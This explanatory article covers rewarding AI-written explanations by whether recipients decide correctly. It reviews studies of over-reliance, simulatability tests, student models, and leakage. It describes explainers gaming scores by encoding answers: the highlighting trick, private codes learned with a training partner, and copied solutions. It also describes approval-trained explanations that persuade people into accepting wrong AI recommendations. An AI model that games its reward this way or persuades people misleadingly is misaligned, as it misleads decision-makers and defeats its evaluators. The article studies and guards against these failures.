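# Rewarding explanations by their effect on recipients' decision accuracy

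## What it means to reward an explanation for the decisions it leads to

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A model that flags a hotel review as fake may point to the suspicious phrases, and a model that recommends a biopsy may mark the part of the scan that matters most. To train a model to explain better, developers need a score to maximize, so they first have to decide what makes one explanation better than another. They can ask people which explanation they find clearer or more convincing, or they can give the explanation to someone with a decision to make and check whether the decision turns out right. Checking decisions is harder because it requires a decision-maker and a known right answer. The two approaches sometimes favour different explanations.

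The recipient is the person or model that gets the explanation and then makes a decision. For example, it could be a doctor or a small language model that reads a note about a scan and then gives a diagnosis.

### Training by reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores an action. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. After many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

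For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the model's whole reply, which usually earns a single reward. A policy that writes explanations takes a case, such as a scan with a diagnosis, and produces an explanation of it.

Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, and people cannot score every draft that training produces. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, typically choices between two replies to the same prompt, and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each reply a score and is trained to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores in place of human judgements.

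The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough can end up with replies that score well and are no good. The usual brake, as Lambert describes it, is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,e)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x,e)$ is the reward for reply $e$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one gives it more room to pursue reward.

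### Two rewards for the same explanation

A decision-accuracy reward depends on whether the recipient of an explanation decides correctly, whereas an approval reward depends on how clear, convincing or likeable people (or a model of people) judge the explanation to be. Switching between them changes the reward $r$ and the data developers need to compute it, but the rest of the training process can stay the same. Developers can compute an approval reward without knowing the right answer to the case, but for a decision-accuracy reward they need both the right answer and a recipient's decision, real or predicted. Both differ from rewarding a model for getting its own answer right, since a model can be right and still write an explanation that helps nobody.

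Suppose a claims handler rules on 100 insurance claims with help from an AI whose recommendation is right on 80 of them. The AI can attach either a polished paragraph arguing for its recommendation or a plain list of the documents it used, including any that conflict with the recommendation. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Readers who prefer it | Correct rulings, AI right (80 claims) | Correct rulings, AI wrong (20 claims) | Total correct |
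|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished paragraph | 70% | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Plain list | 30% | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| None | – | 74 | 6 | 80 |

Training on approval makes the AI more likely to write the polished paragraph, but the handler makes slightly worse decisions with it than with no explanation. The paragraph is persuasive even for the 20 claims where the AI's recommendation is wrong, and the handler accepts 18 of those recommendations. Researchers call this error over-reliance. Training on decision accuracy makes the AI more likely to write the list, even though most readers like it less.

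### The objective

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal of such training in a general form, equivalent to this weighted average:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,\sum_{e}\pi(e\mid x)\,\sum_{a}P_H(a\mid x,e)\,U(a,y)$$

Here $D(x,y)$ is how often a case $x$ with right answer $y$ comes up. The policy $\pi$ generates an explanation $e$ of that case with probability $\pi(e\mid x)$. A recipient sees the case and the explanation and chooses an action $a$, and $P_H$ describes how actions vary across recipients. The utility function $U$ scores the action against the right answer, and $J$ is the average score over cases, explanations and recipients. If $U$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, $J$ is the expected share of correct decisions.

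$U$ can also reflect unequal stakes. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while no biopsy scores a fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The physician does best by ordering the biopsy whenever the chance of disease exceeds $\epsilon$, so an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps physicians judge correctly whether the chance is above $\epsilon$.

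The same paper defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the recipient's expected score with the explanation minus the expected score without it. In the insurance example, that is +4 points for the list and −2 for the paragraph. Subtracting the no-explanation score shows whether the explanation helps. If the AI's recommendations stay fixed, the subtraction does not change which explainer scores best, because the no-explanation score does not depend on the explainer.

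Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the AI's prediction, and knows how they relate to the truth, gains nothing from an explanation based only on those two things, because it cannot contain new information. Real recipients overlook things and weigh evidence badly, and an explanation helps by getting them to use information they already had. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the population of recipients, and a different explanation may score better with a different population.

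A gain in accuracy also does not guarantee that the explanation conveyed a reason. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlights from a standard method for marking influential words had raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlights on random words had raised it by 7.

A harder objection, raised in the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post about the framework, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, concerns $U$ itself. One reader imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she is likely to regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students will sign up out of indignation. If $U$ measures later regret, that explanation counts as harmful, even though the students may have understood it well and decided that something else mattered more. Hullman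 agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. A decision-accuracy reward takes $U$ as given, so it is easiest to justify when recipients and developers agree on what a correct decision is.

### Evidence that liking and accuracy come apart

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, ran two online experiments with photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either four example plates that it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw examples in one half of the session and lists in the other.

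In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this kind of task as a stand-in for real use. It measures simulatability, which is how well a recipient can predict a model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. People predicted correctly 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% said they would rather work with the AI that gave examples.

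The other experiment had 102 people judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. The preference was reversed, with 63% preferring the AI with ingredient lists and 65% trusting it more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and only 48% of the time with lists. When the AI was right, they gave the right answer 78% of the time with examples and 81% with lists, a difference that could be due to chance.

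This is good evidence that people's preferences did not match their ability to catch the AI's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about overall accuracy, where Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the two explanations. Weighting their figures by how often the AI was right gives roughly 74% for examples and 73% for lists, so a reward based only on decision accuracy would have been almost the same for both. Taken at face value, the same figures would put lists ahead overall if the AI were right on more than five plates in six. Explanations of either kind seemed to help, with 74% of decisions correct against 68% for the recommendation alone, though the comparison group was only those 19 people. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

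They suspect that mental effort accounts for the reversal. Predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can skip it and follow the recommendation. This is consistent with a small follow-up in which eleven people did the real task while talking through their reasoning, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. If they are right, this is a particular problem for approval rewards, because asking people to compare two explanations makes them read more closely than they may in ordinary use.

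A larger and more recent experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), varied persuasiveness directly. Its 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read a prose explanation, which the researchers had prompted the model to write neutrally, persuasively, or in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". Each combination of task and condition had 40 people, and each person made 20 scored decisions.

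The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as persuasion rose, but they found no significant effect of the explanations on accuracy in either direction (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and the increase with ordinary persuasion was borderline. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance appeared to fall on cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve accuracy.

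Marusich and colleagues used automatic text classifiers to confirm that the three styles differed in persuasiveness, but readers may not have agreed with the classifiers. Reliance tapered off in the propaganda condition, perhaps because people found the explanations overblown. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the explanations people like best do harm. It does suggest that a developer who rewards persuasive explanations may get more agreement with the AI but no more correct decisions. Shu and colleagues have since made a more direct comparison using trained models. People chose explanations from a preference-trained model over those from an untrained model 62.2% of the time, but decided correctly on only 54.3% of trials with them, compared with 63.7% with explanations from a model trained on human decisions.

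### Where the idea came from

The case for judging explanations by their use is older than this kind of training. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one. They sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. The closest involve "real humans, real tasks". To test a system meant to help doctors diagnose patients, for example, researchers would have doctors diagnose patients with it. Simplified tasks with lay people are cheaper. One such task is picking the better of two explanations, which is in effect the judgement behind an approval reward. The evaluations furthest from real use involve no people and score a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree.

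Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted better tests of explanations, but did not propose using the test score as a training reward. They thought any such test should include human-written explanations as a baseline. One of their examples was a system that gives homework hints, judged by whether students do better on a test afterwards.

Later work has used several kinds of recipient as the decision-maker. Some researchers use a student model, a second AI model whose accuracy measures the explanation's value. Querying it takes few resources, but an explainer can raise its own score through leakage, which means giving away the answer without conveying any reasons. Others use people, either directly or through a model that predicts their choices. In tutoring, the recipients are learners, and the scored decisions are their answers on a later test. Other recipients are verifiers, usually weaker models, which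 read a solution and judge whether it is correct.

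## Which decision is scored, and when the explanation is in view

For any of these recipients, an explanation's gain over a baseline is the difference in the share of correct decisions:

$$V=\Pr(a_e=t)-\Pr(a_0=t)$$

The target $t$ is the answer that counts as correct. The decision $a_e$ comes from a recipient who got the explanation, and $a_0$ comes from one in the baseline condition. Researchers must choose the target, whether recipients can still see the explanation while they decide, and what the baseline recipients get. These choices can change which explanation scores best.

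### The true answer or the model's own answer

The obvious way to score a decision is to compare it with the truth. Shu and colleagues, for example, had people judge whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post, and counted a judgement as correct if it matched the actual author.

The other common target is the AI's own output, right or wrong, and a score against it measures simulatability. An auditor may want this score because a recipient who can predict a model's mistakes has learned something about the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the recipient sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the recipient sees an input, the output and the explanation, and predicts what the model would do with an altered input.

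The targets reward different answers when the model is wrong. In the earlier insurance example, the handler ruled correctly more often with the plain list, but agreed with the AI more often with the polished paragraph (on 94 claims, compared with 80 for the list). Rewarding agreement would therefore favour the paragraph. A proper simulatability test would hide the AI's recommendation and ask the handler to predict it, but the handler would still earn credit for reproducing the AI's errors.

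When the model is usually right, recipients can predict it fairly well just by solving the problem themselves. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, gave people a sentence and the four words a classifier had weighted most heavily in an earlier sentence. People then judged how the two sentences were related. Their answers matched the classifier's 72% of the time and were correct 83% of the time.

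Language models take the same shortcut. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, even without seeing an explanation, they can agree closely with the model they are supposed to predict, and that in many cases adding an explanation does not change their prediction. Explicitly telling them to simulate another model generally lowered their scores.

One remedy is to choose cases where the model's output differs from the correct answer. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, had people predict the output of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was right on 93.5% of reviews, so the researchers picked a set on which it was right only half the time. Someone who judged every review correctly but learned nothing about the model would match its output on half of them.

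### Deciding with the explanation or after learning from it

A claims handler will have the AI's explanation on screen for every claim, so it makes sense to test the handler with the explanation in view. A learner will later have to make decisions without explanations. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of someone applying to graduate school who studies past applications, the committee's decisions and its reasons for them. If the reasons were useful, the applicant should be better at predicting decisions on new applications that don't yet come with reasons.

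Their test follows the same pattern. One student model trains on inputs and a teacher model's outputs, and another also trains on explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations, and the value of the explanations is the difference in accuracy between the two students.

Scoring the student's decisions on other cases after training gives an explanation credit only for what carries over to those cases. Pointing out that a receipt is dated after the fire may correct one ruling without improving the next hundred. The score also depends on how the student uses explanations in training, so a good explanation will score zero if the student cannot use it.

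### What the explanation has to beat

Suppose the insurance handler would rule correctly on 70 of the 100 claims without AI. This figure, like the others in the example, is invented.

| What the handler gets | Correct rulings | Gain over no AI | Gain over bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70 | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 80 | +10 | – |
| Recommendation and paragraph | 78 | +8 | −2 |
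| Recommendation and list | 84 | +14 | +4 |

The handler decides more accurately with the recommendation and the paragraph than with no AI, but less accurately than with the recommendation alone. If the handler will see the recommendation anyway, the recommendation alone is the right baseline. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with all three conditions, in which AI predictions tended to help people but explanations added no specific benefit.

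Shu and colleagues used the no-AI baseline. Their explanations listed features to look for and gave no verdict, because the researchers wanted to guide readers' attention without making the decision for them. After adjustment for differences between readers and posts, accuracy was 50.2% with the post alone and 63.8% with explanations from the model trained on human decisions, a gain of 13.6 points. A bare AI verdict could be a much harder baseline to beat. When the researchers prompted the language model Qwen 3.6 to act as a reader, it judged 76.4% of posts correctly, even with ordinary explanations, so people who copied its verdicts might have done about 13 points better than people with the trained model's explanations. This is a rough inference, because the model judged a different set of posts and people do not always follow an AI's verdict.

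The gain from an explanation also depends on how well the recipient does without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that the gain can be close to zero when recipients already do well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore also reports a normalised gain, which matches the gain divided by the largest gain possible. Explanations from the small model Qwen 3 0.6B raised accuracy at predicting its outputs from 65.73% to 69.51%. This gain of 3.78 points is about 11% of the 34.27 points available.

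Even after normalising, an explanation's effect depends on who receives it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak simulators predict those models better than they could from the transcript alone, but made strong simulators' predictions worse. The explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, and these misled the strong simulators.

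An empty explanation, such as random highlights, can also serve as a baseline. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, the real highlights gained only 3 points over random ones, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

### Leakage

Keeping the explanation in view makes it possible to score well by cheating. Pruthi and colleagues describe a trivial explanation that does this. Suppose a model classifies a 100-word film review as positive or negative and highlights ten of the words as its explanation.

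1. If the output is positive, the explainer highlights words 1 to 10.
2. If the output is negative, it highlights words 11 to 20.
3. After a few examples, the recipient works out the rule.
4. From then on, the recipient looks at where the highlighting starts and names the output without reading the review.

The recipient now predicts the model perfectly, although the highlighted words may have nothing to do with its output. If the target is the truth, the recipient is right exactly as often as the model. Without the highlights at test time, the rule is useless, because the recipient has only the review. The student models in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments gained little or nothing from the trivial explanation.

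Removing the explanation does not rule out every trick, since an explanation that listed all the teacher model's weights would still let a student copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by allowing only formats people can understand, such as highlighted words, and by using students built differently from the teacher.

Explanations that people write in good faith also give away the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) showed annotators the explanations and answer options for multiple-choice questions, but not the questions themselves. Annotators picked the right answer 43% of the time with one collection of explanations and 78% with a more carefully written one, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Every explanation in the second collection also discussed the right option first, so a model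 could learn to find the answer from its position, much as in the highlighting trick.

An explanation can give away the answer and still be informative. One question asks which Spanish-speaking North American country is a good place for a cup of coffee, and the explanation says that Mexico is among the largest coffee producers, which both names the answer and gives a reason for it. Even an explanation that leaves out the verdict can strongly hint at it while pointing out a useful cue. One AI-written post in Shu and colleagues' data has the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous". An explanation could call this a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or informal emotional language, which suggests a person.

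### The communication game

The risk is greatest when explainer and recipient train together, because they can develop a private code. Treviso and Martins set up such a game. A classifier $C$ labels an input $x$, an explainer $E$ picks out some of its words, and a "layperson" $L$, human or machine, tries to recover the label from those words. Their communication success rate is the share of inputs for which this works:

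$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x_n)=L(E(x_n,C(x_n)))\big]$$

They kept the machine layperson simple, since a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. When training the pair together, they barred the explainer from choosing very common function words. They also gradually changed how often it could see the classifier's label, ending at 20% of the time, and rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state.

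This worked well on film reviews, where people given messages averaging 2.7 words recovered the classifier's label 96.75% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the best of the other explainers. On sentence pairs, the machine layperson recovered the label 93.5% of the time, but people did so only 58% of the time. People also reached the true answer less often with these messages than with words that human annotators had highlighted (70% against 83.25%). The explainer had probably found signals that worked for its training partner but meant little to anyone else.

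### Adjusting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the explanation in view and tried to correct for leakage afterwards. Their recipient was a small language model, T5-Base, trained to predict another model's outputs. It predicted each output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. A case counted as leaking if the recipient predicted the output correctly from the explanation alone.

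They then measured how much the explanation added to the input, separately for the $n_1$ leaking cases and the $n_0$ non-leaking ones:

$$G_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\big(c_i(x,e)-c_i(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\,(G_0+G_1)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction for case $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The leaking and non-leaking groups get equal weight because the leaking cases would otherwise dominate the score. By this test, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% on sentence pairs.

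The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, T5-Base predicted 92.31% of outputs correctly with one model's explanations and 90.11% with human ones. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.31 and the human ones scored 14.73.

Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations from 1 to 5. Whether an explanation gave away the answer predicted the ratings better than whether it helped T5-Base when combined with the input. Rewarding approval may therefore also encourage leakage.

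The leakage test is imperfect. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place in 600 cases. T5-Base had classed 214 of these as non-leaking, but the researchers could identify the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of those 214.

Pruthi and colleagues found a more basic problem. The score is undefined if every explanation leaks, and it can be high if all but one do. Suppose a simulator gets 70% of outputs right from the input alone, and 999 of 1,000 explanations use the highlighting trick. In the leaking group, accuracy rises to 100%, so $G_1$ is about 30 points. $G_0$ depends on the one remaining case. If that explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, $G_0$ is 100 and the final score is about 65. If it changes nothing, the score is about 15, and if it makes a right prediction wrong, about −35. Splitting the cases keeps the leaking group from dominating the average,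 but an explanation that only encodes the output still earns full credit within that group.

Hase and colleagues tried training against leakage too, with the reward

$$r=\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid x,e)-(1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y\mid e)$$

where $\hat y$ is the output to predict, $p$ is the probability the simulator gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. An explanation earns reward for helping alongside the input and loses reward for giving away the output by itself. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable. A gradient-based version of the same idea cut leakage for one model from 86% to 75%, but only one of its four changes in adjusted score was statistically significant.

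### How much an explanation could add

A gain of 4 points may be most of what was possible or very little of it. Guo and colleagues estimate the ceiling with the ideal reasoner from their proof, a decision-maker who always takes the action with the highest expected score. Let $R_X$ be this decision-maker's average score after seeing the case. An explanation that draws only on the case and the AI's prediction cannot lift anyone above $R_X$. If a recipient scores $B_0$ without the explanation, then

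$$\text{gain from the explanation}\;\le\;R_X-B_0$$

Suppose an ideal decision-maker with the full insurance file would rule correctly on 90 claims. The handler gets 80 right with only the recommendation, so an explanation could add at most 10 correct rulings, and the plain list adds 4.

Researchers can use the same idea to check whether a task is worth studying by comparing $R_X$ with $R_\varnothing$, the ideal score for someone who knows only how common each answer is. For a biopsy decision based on patient records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues put the difference at 0.12, roughly a quarter of $R_\varnothing$, so there was room for explanations to help. Researchers can also check how much useful information people's unaided decisions already reflect. In earlier experiments on judging whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations added almost no useful information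 to what those decisions already reflected, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

The ceiling is an estimate that depends partly on how similar cases are grouped. If every review in a dataset is unique, an ideal decision-maker could match each one to its answer and score perfectly, but that score would not show how accurately it could judge new reviews. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the result on held-out data.

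People can also exceed the ceiling if they know something that is not in the file, as a doctor who has examined the patient might. Guo and colleagues address this by giving the ideal decision-maker people's unaided decisions as extra evidence. The ceiling also fails if the explainer has seen the right answer, because the explanation can then pass on information that neither the case nor the AI's prediction contains.

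A recipient at the other extreme knows nothing about how cases, predictions and right answers are related. Guo and colleagues point out that such a person has no grounds for judging the AI's prediction or the explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation directly gives information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right.

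## Scoring explanations by what a student model learns

A student model can take the place of the graduate-school applicant who studies past admissions decisions. It can train on thousands of explained examples, far more than a human volunteer would read, and researchers can train a fresh copy for each kind of explanation they compare. Pruthi and colleagues used student models to rank existing explanation methods. Later researchers used the student's results to train the explainer.

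### How students learn from marked words

The test described earlier compares a student trained with explanations to one trained without them, and neither sees explanations when it is tested. In the main experiments, the teacher was a text classifier, and the explanations marked the words that mattered most to its output. Each student's score is its simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs on which it agrees with the teacher:

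$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big]$$

Here $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's label for input $x$ and $f_S(x)$ is the student's. The correct labels play no part.

Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways for a student to use the marks. The first, attention regularisation, uses the attention weights in many language models, which set how much each word counts when the model processes a text. Training penalises the student for putting attention on unmarked words. The second, multitask learning, trains the student to predict both the label and the marks, using mostly the same parameters for both. If the marks are related to the label, learning to predict one should help with the other.

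The researchers first checked that student models could learn from human explanations. They trained BERT-base, a small language model, on film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that would encourage or discourage a viewer. Attention regularisation raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 examples, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. Multitask learning did not help with 600 examples and added 1.4 points with 1,200. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlights (a correlation of −0.72), so the score responds at least to crude differences in quality.

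### Ranking the highlighting methods

The main experiment used a machine teacher, a BERT-base classifier of film reviews, and seven popular methods for finding the words that influenced its predictions. The methods needed testing because they disagreed with one another. When each picked the most influential tenth of the words in a review, all but one pair of methods had 30% or less of their picks in common.

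These are some of the simulation accuracies for a BERT-base student trained with attention regularisation:

| Words marked during training | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Trivial code for the label | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

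LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a blank to the real text. The teacher's attention weights did best. With 1,000 examples, they raised the student's agreement with the teacher by 2.4 points, which removed over a quarter of the remaining disagreements.

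The trivial code, which is the highlighting trick described earlier, lowered this student's score by 8.7 points, probably because training forced the student to attend to the opening of every review regardless of its content. With multitask learning and 4,000 examples, the drop was only 0.2 points.

An older type of student with no attention mechanism, trained on 4,000 examples, scored 71.1% without marks and 78.1% with the teacher's attention weights. But it also scored 75.8% with random marks and 77.4% with the trivial code, so most of the apparent gain may have come from having any second task at all. With 8,000 examples, the trivial code added 0.6 points and the attention weights added 3.2. Comparing explanations with random marks is therefore safer than comparing them with no marks.

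Pruthi and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to compare the rankings of methods that different students produced. When they changed how a given student learned from the marks, the average agreement between rankings was 0.64. When they changed the student, it was 0.65 with attention regularisation and 0.47 with multitask learning. Across all combinations of student and way of learning, the average was 0.52, which means that two setups put a given pair of methods in the same order about three times in four. Changing only a student's size and training settings had little effect on the ranking ($\tau$ = 0.95). The type of student thus affects the ranking much more than its tuning does, and Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several types and checking the result with the intended users.

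The benefit of explanations also depends on the amount of training data. On a question-answering task, the teacher's explanations added 7.9 points to the student's score with 250 examples and nothing with 16,000. A student with enough examples can learn the teacher's patterns of answering without explanations.

### Training the explainer through the student

Pruthi and colleagues suggested using their score to train explainers. The difficulty is that an explanation affects the score only by changing how the student learns, so the explainer needs to know how a small change in the marks would alter the trained student. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, solved this by treating it as two nested problems:

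$$\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(\theta)+\beta L_{\text{expl}}(\theta,\phi)\big]$$

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(\theta^*(\phi))\big]$$

The student's parameters are $\theta$ and the explainer's are $\phi$. $L_{\text{sim}}$ measures how badly the student matches the teacher's outputs, and $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the student's explanations are from the explainer's. In the inner problem, the student learns from outputs and explanations together. In the outer problem, the explainer changes so that the resulting student matches the teacher better on other inputs, for which it has no explanations.

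Training a student to completion for every adjustment of the explainer would take far too much computation. Fernandes and colleagues instead trained the student for one step, calculated how the explainer's settings had affected the result, adjusted the explainer, and continued with the same student.

The explainer was deliberately very simple. The film-review teacher had 48 attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and the explainer learned only how much each head should count. This limits its ability to develop a private code with the recipient, which can happen when the two train together.

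With 500 film reviews, the median student agreed with the teacher on 81.7% of cases without explanations, 84.8% with the best fixed method and 91.5% with the learned explainer. With 2,000 reviews, the best fixed method reached 91.5% and the learned explainer 92.8%. The learned explainer's advantage was much smaller on photographs, at 0.6 points with 2,250 training images and almost zero with 9,000. On a third task, scoring machine translations, students did clearly better with the learned explainer than without explanations, but one fixed method did slightly better than the learned explainer when students had the most data.

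The results also depended heavily on the form of the explainer. The successful version used a function that gives many heads zero weight. Replacing it with a more common function that gives every head some weight lowered the correlation between student and teacher on the translation task from 0.863 to 0.744. The explainer was still optimised for the student's learning, but its students did worse than those given no explanations, whose correlation was 0.772.

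Three volunteers ranked explanations of image classifications by how closely they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision, and the learned explanations came first. The learned explanations also matched human highlights in film reviews better than the fixed methods did. Both tests measure whether explanations look right to people, which is closer to approval than to decision accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the classifier's decisions, and an earlier small study with crowdworkers by Pruthi and colleagues found no reliable gain from attention highlights.

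### Rewarding a teacher that writes explanations

Language models can write out a full line of reasoning, which is a broader kind of explanation than highlighted words. Developers already use such reasoning for distillation, in which a student model trains on text from another, usually stronger, model. They usually train a large model to solve problems, then train students to imitate its reasoning. This rewards the large model for correct answers, even though its reasoning will be used to teach students.

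In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave the teacher a question with its correct solution and had it write the reasoning that connects them. The student's target is therefore the correct solution, whereas Pruthi and colleagues scored students on matching the teacher's output.

The first part of the reward checks whether the explanation $e$ makes the solution $s$ likely in the eyes of a student model that has read the question $q$:

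$$r^{\text{SS}}=\operatorname*{avg}_k\,\log\pi_S(s_k\mid q,e,s_{<k})+\alpha\,\min_k\,\log\pi_S(s_k\mid q,e,s_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $s_k$ is the $k$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the solution, and $s_{<k}$ is everything before it. The log-probability is 0 when the student is certain of a token and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely. The formula averages the log-probabilities over the solution and gives the least likely token a small extra weight. The result is a graded stand-in for a correct decision, so it can distinguish a better explanation from a worse one even on problems the student would almost never answer correctly.

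It also invites leakage, because the student reads the explanation while the reward is being computed. A teacher could simply copy the solution into its explanation, and the student would then find every token of the solution highly predictable. The second part of the reward blocks this shortcut:

$$r^{\text{KL}}=\operatorname*{avg}_j\,d_j+\alpha\,\max_j\,d_j,\qquad d_j=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,s,e_{<j})\,\big\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,e_{<j})\big)$$

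$$r=r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda\,r^{\text{KL}}$$

At each token of the explanation, $d_j$ compares the next-token probabilities of the teacher $\pi_T$, which has the solution, with those of the student, which has only the question and the explanation so far. The reward falls when a step makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. Cetin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 0.01.

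Suppose, as an invented example, that the teacher gives a particular next step a probability of 90% and the student gives it 0.1%. If all other next steps are treated as a single alternative, the divergence is about 5.9. If the teacher first writes a sentence that motivates the step, the student's probability might rise to 30%, which would reduce the divergence to about 0.8. The penalty therefore favors explanations that fill in gaps. A copied solution scores badly because the student, given only the question, assigns a low probability to an explanation that opens with a finished answer.

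The minimum and maximum terms guard against a different trick. With averages alone, a teacher can hide one baffling step among many easy ones, so longer explanations would score better without good reason.

### What students learned from the written explanations

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, after a short warm-up on existing reasoning examples. The teacher then wrote explanations for the same problems, and students trained on the unedited explanations. The strongest comparison used reasoning on the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Other developers had cleaned up that reasoning with another model. The table gives students' average scores on three tests: competition problems from AIME 2024, the 500 problems of MATH 500, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

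| Student's training material | 7B student, 1,000 examples | 7B student, 17,000 examples | 32B student, 1,000 examples | 32B student, 17,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Edited DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained 7B teacher's explanations | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

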